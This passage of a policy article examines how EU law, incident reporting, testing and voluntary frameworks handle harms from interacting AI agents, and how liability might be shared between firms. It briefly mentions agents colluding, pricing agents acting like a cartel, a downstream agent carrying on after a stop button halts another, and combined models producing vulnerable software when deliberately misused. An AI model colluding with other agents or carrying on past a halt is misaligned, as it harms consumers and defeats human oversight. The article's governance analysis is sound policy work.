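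The stop button must halt the high-risk system, but if that system has already passed work to another company's agent, that agent can carry on.

### Where the AI Act misses interactions

Different rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, finds that the code already addresses interacting agents. The code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, and calls for techniques that make groups of agents safe.

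Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that such tests will miss some dangers because they examine one model at a time. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined and in under 3% when used separately. The experiment shows that separate tests can miss a danger. But it was about people who deliberately combine models to misuse them, so it doesn't show how often two companies' agents would create a danger by accident.

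The Commission has partly addressed systems made of several agents. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, components that together influence a high-risk decision count as one system. If one of the shop's agents summarises job applications and another ranks them, the rules cover both, even though the summarising agent decides nothing. But the guidelines don't help when separately owned agents cause harm together and none of them has a high-risk purpose. For example, ten shops' pricing agents could together push up the price of lamps.

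Incident reports can also each cover only part of an event. Suppose a lender's credit agent asks a data company's agent for applicants' incomes. The lender's agent expects income before tax, the data agent sends income after tax, and thousands of people are refused loans they could afford. The provider of the credit system would report a serious incident to a national authority. The developer of the underlying model would report to the EU's AI Office if its model was powerful enough to be covered. The data company might have no duty to report. Each report could be accurate without mentioning that the two agents defined income differently.

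Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop a procedure for joint investigations, with rules on what companies must share with one another. She also wants researchers, campaigners and users to be able to report suspected incidents, because an outsider may be the first to notice that several lenders' agents are refusing the same people. The Act already requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider can examine only its own side of the interaction.

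Testing is harder to mandate, since no provider can test its agent with every agent it might meet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that companies may struggle to coordinate joint evaluations. Nugteren proposes testing types of situation, such as competitive pressure or conflicting instructions, and making developers declare where they have done no tests with other agents. The declaration would take little effort and would show a buyer like the shop which tests it still has to run.

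A more ambitious proposal, by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo, whom Nugteren cites, would expand the high-risk category to include any system above a certain level of autonomy, whatever it is used for. This would cover agents that the current list of uses misses, but it could also impose heavy duties on an agent that only searches the web. Nugteren would therefore also consider which tools an agent can use and whether it starts tasks without a prompt. That is a better test, because an agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than an equally autonomous agent without that access.

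She doesn't want the AI Act to cover everything. Competition law may work better against pricing agents that behave like a cartel, and energy, healthcare and finance may need their own rules.

### Voluntary frameworks and disclosure

Governments and research groups have also published voluntary guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a model governance framework for agents in January 2026. According to Nugteren, it warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others and create a risk for the whole system. Reid and colleagues cite it for two controls: labelling data with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping which data crosses from one organisation to another. In the lending example, such a map would at least have shown both companies that income figures were passing between them.

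The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on the subject in Paris in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists the five areas for action that came out of it:

- Identify agents, through standard IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate how agents behave with other systems, including under conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
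- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works at the agents' speed.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise good behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

The memo's title also promises thresholds for governing groups of agents, but the foundation's announcement doesn't give any.

The five areas overlap heavily with what Reid and colleagues found missing on the open internet, so the two groups largely agree on the problem. They are less clear about who should solve it. The workshop brought together 40 experts, and the follow-up seminar, described in the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), was partly about who should carry out each action.

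Proposals from another workshop, in August 2026, overlap with these. AI Frontiers describes IDs for agents, limits on what agents can do in the financial system, and "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. Similar reports on agents still in testing might have warned Hugging Face, since OpenAI's staff had seen the message board weeks before the attack.

Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly record failures that have become public. Companies worried about their reputation have little reason to volunteer the rest. OpenAI did report on the July attack, but it chose what to disclose. A legal duty could set the minimum that a company must disclose, whether or not the incident is already public.

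Some writers look to older international regimes for a model. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* points to maritime law, which obliges states to cooperate, and calls for registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting. Ships, like agents, meet outside any one country's control. But ships take years to build, while an orchestrator can start a thousand sub-agents in the time it takes to register one. A registry of owners would therefore be more practical than a registry of every agent.

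### Who pays when two firms' agents cause harm

Suppose the shop sells lamps with lithium batteries and sends them through an online delivery marketplace. Its agent marks a parcel "standard", meaning standard speed. The courier's agent takes the word to mean that the parcel contains nothing hazardous and loads it next to a heater. Each agent has followed its own owner's rules, but the battery catches fire and destroys £9,000 of another company's furniture.

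The argument for making deployers pay is that they chose the agents, gave them authority and profit from their work. A 2024 case supports this view. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case was a small claim between one company and its customer, so it doesn't settle how two companies should share a loss.

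Only the model's developer can correct a fault in every copy. The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest if the model has a known defect, such as ignoring hazard labels. That case is much weaker here, because the developer did not choose the task or the word "standard" and had no part in bringing the two agents together.

The marketplace can probably prevent the accident most cheaply. Splitting the ambiguous field into "speed" and "hazard" might cost it £2,000, for example, while separate checks by 400 member companies at £100 each would cost £40,000. Economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. However, a marketplace that had to pay for every accident might exclude small companies' agents, and when agents meet on the open internet, there is no marketplace to sue.

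A contract can settle much of this beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies sharing an environment agree on what key terms mean, how to allocate liability and who resolves disputes. But the owner of the furniture did not sign the contract, so the owner's claim depends on the general law.

How much the victim recovers can then depend on the rule for sharing the loss. Suppose a court finds the shop 60% responsible for the £9,000 loss and the courier 40%, and the courier is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the furniture company recovers £5,400. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full £9,000 from the shop, which must then try to claim £3,600 from the courier. This protects the victim, but it gives companies a reason to avoid dealing with agents whose owners couldn't pay.

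The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes the second approach for some harms. It treats software as a product, and where several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any of them. It will cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals, not companies, so it might help a family if the fire had destroyed their sofa, but it wouldn't help the furniture company. The family would also have to show that a product was defective.

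Any such claim depends on evidence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) names inclusivity, visibility and liability as its three guiding principles. The furniture company would need visibility to establish liability, because without both agents' records it couldn't show that one meant speed and the other safety. A court could order the companies to hand over their logs, but only if they had kept them.

Even with complete records, there may be no one to blame, for instance when many companies' agents take reasonable actions that add up to harm. A marketplace could then compensate victims from a common fund. If it handles two million deliveries a year and these losses come to £100,000, a charge of 5p per delivery would cover them. A flat charge gives no company a reason to be careful, so the marketplace would have to charge companies more when their agents were involved in more incidents.

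Making the agent itself liable would solve little, because an agent without money can't pay for the damage it causes. If the law let a company assign its liability to such an agent, the company could keep the profits and the victim would have a claim only against an agent that can't pay. AI Frontiers discusses the possibility that AI systems could one day sue and be sued, and Reid and colleagues note that the question becomes pressing if an agent outlives its owner or never had one. A legislator who wanted agents to answer for harm would have to require them to hold assets or insurance, which somebody would have to fund.
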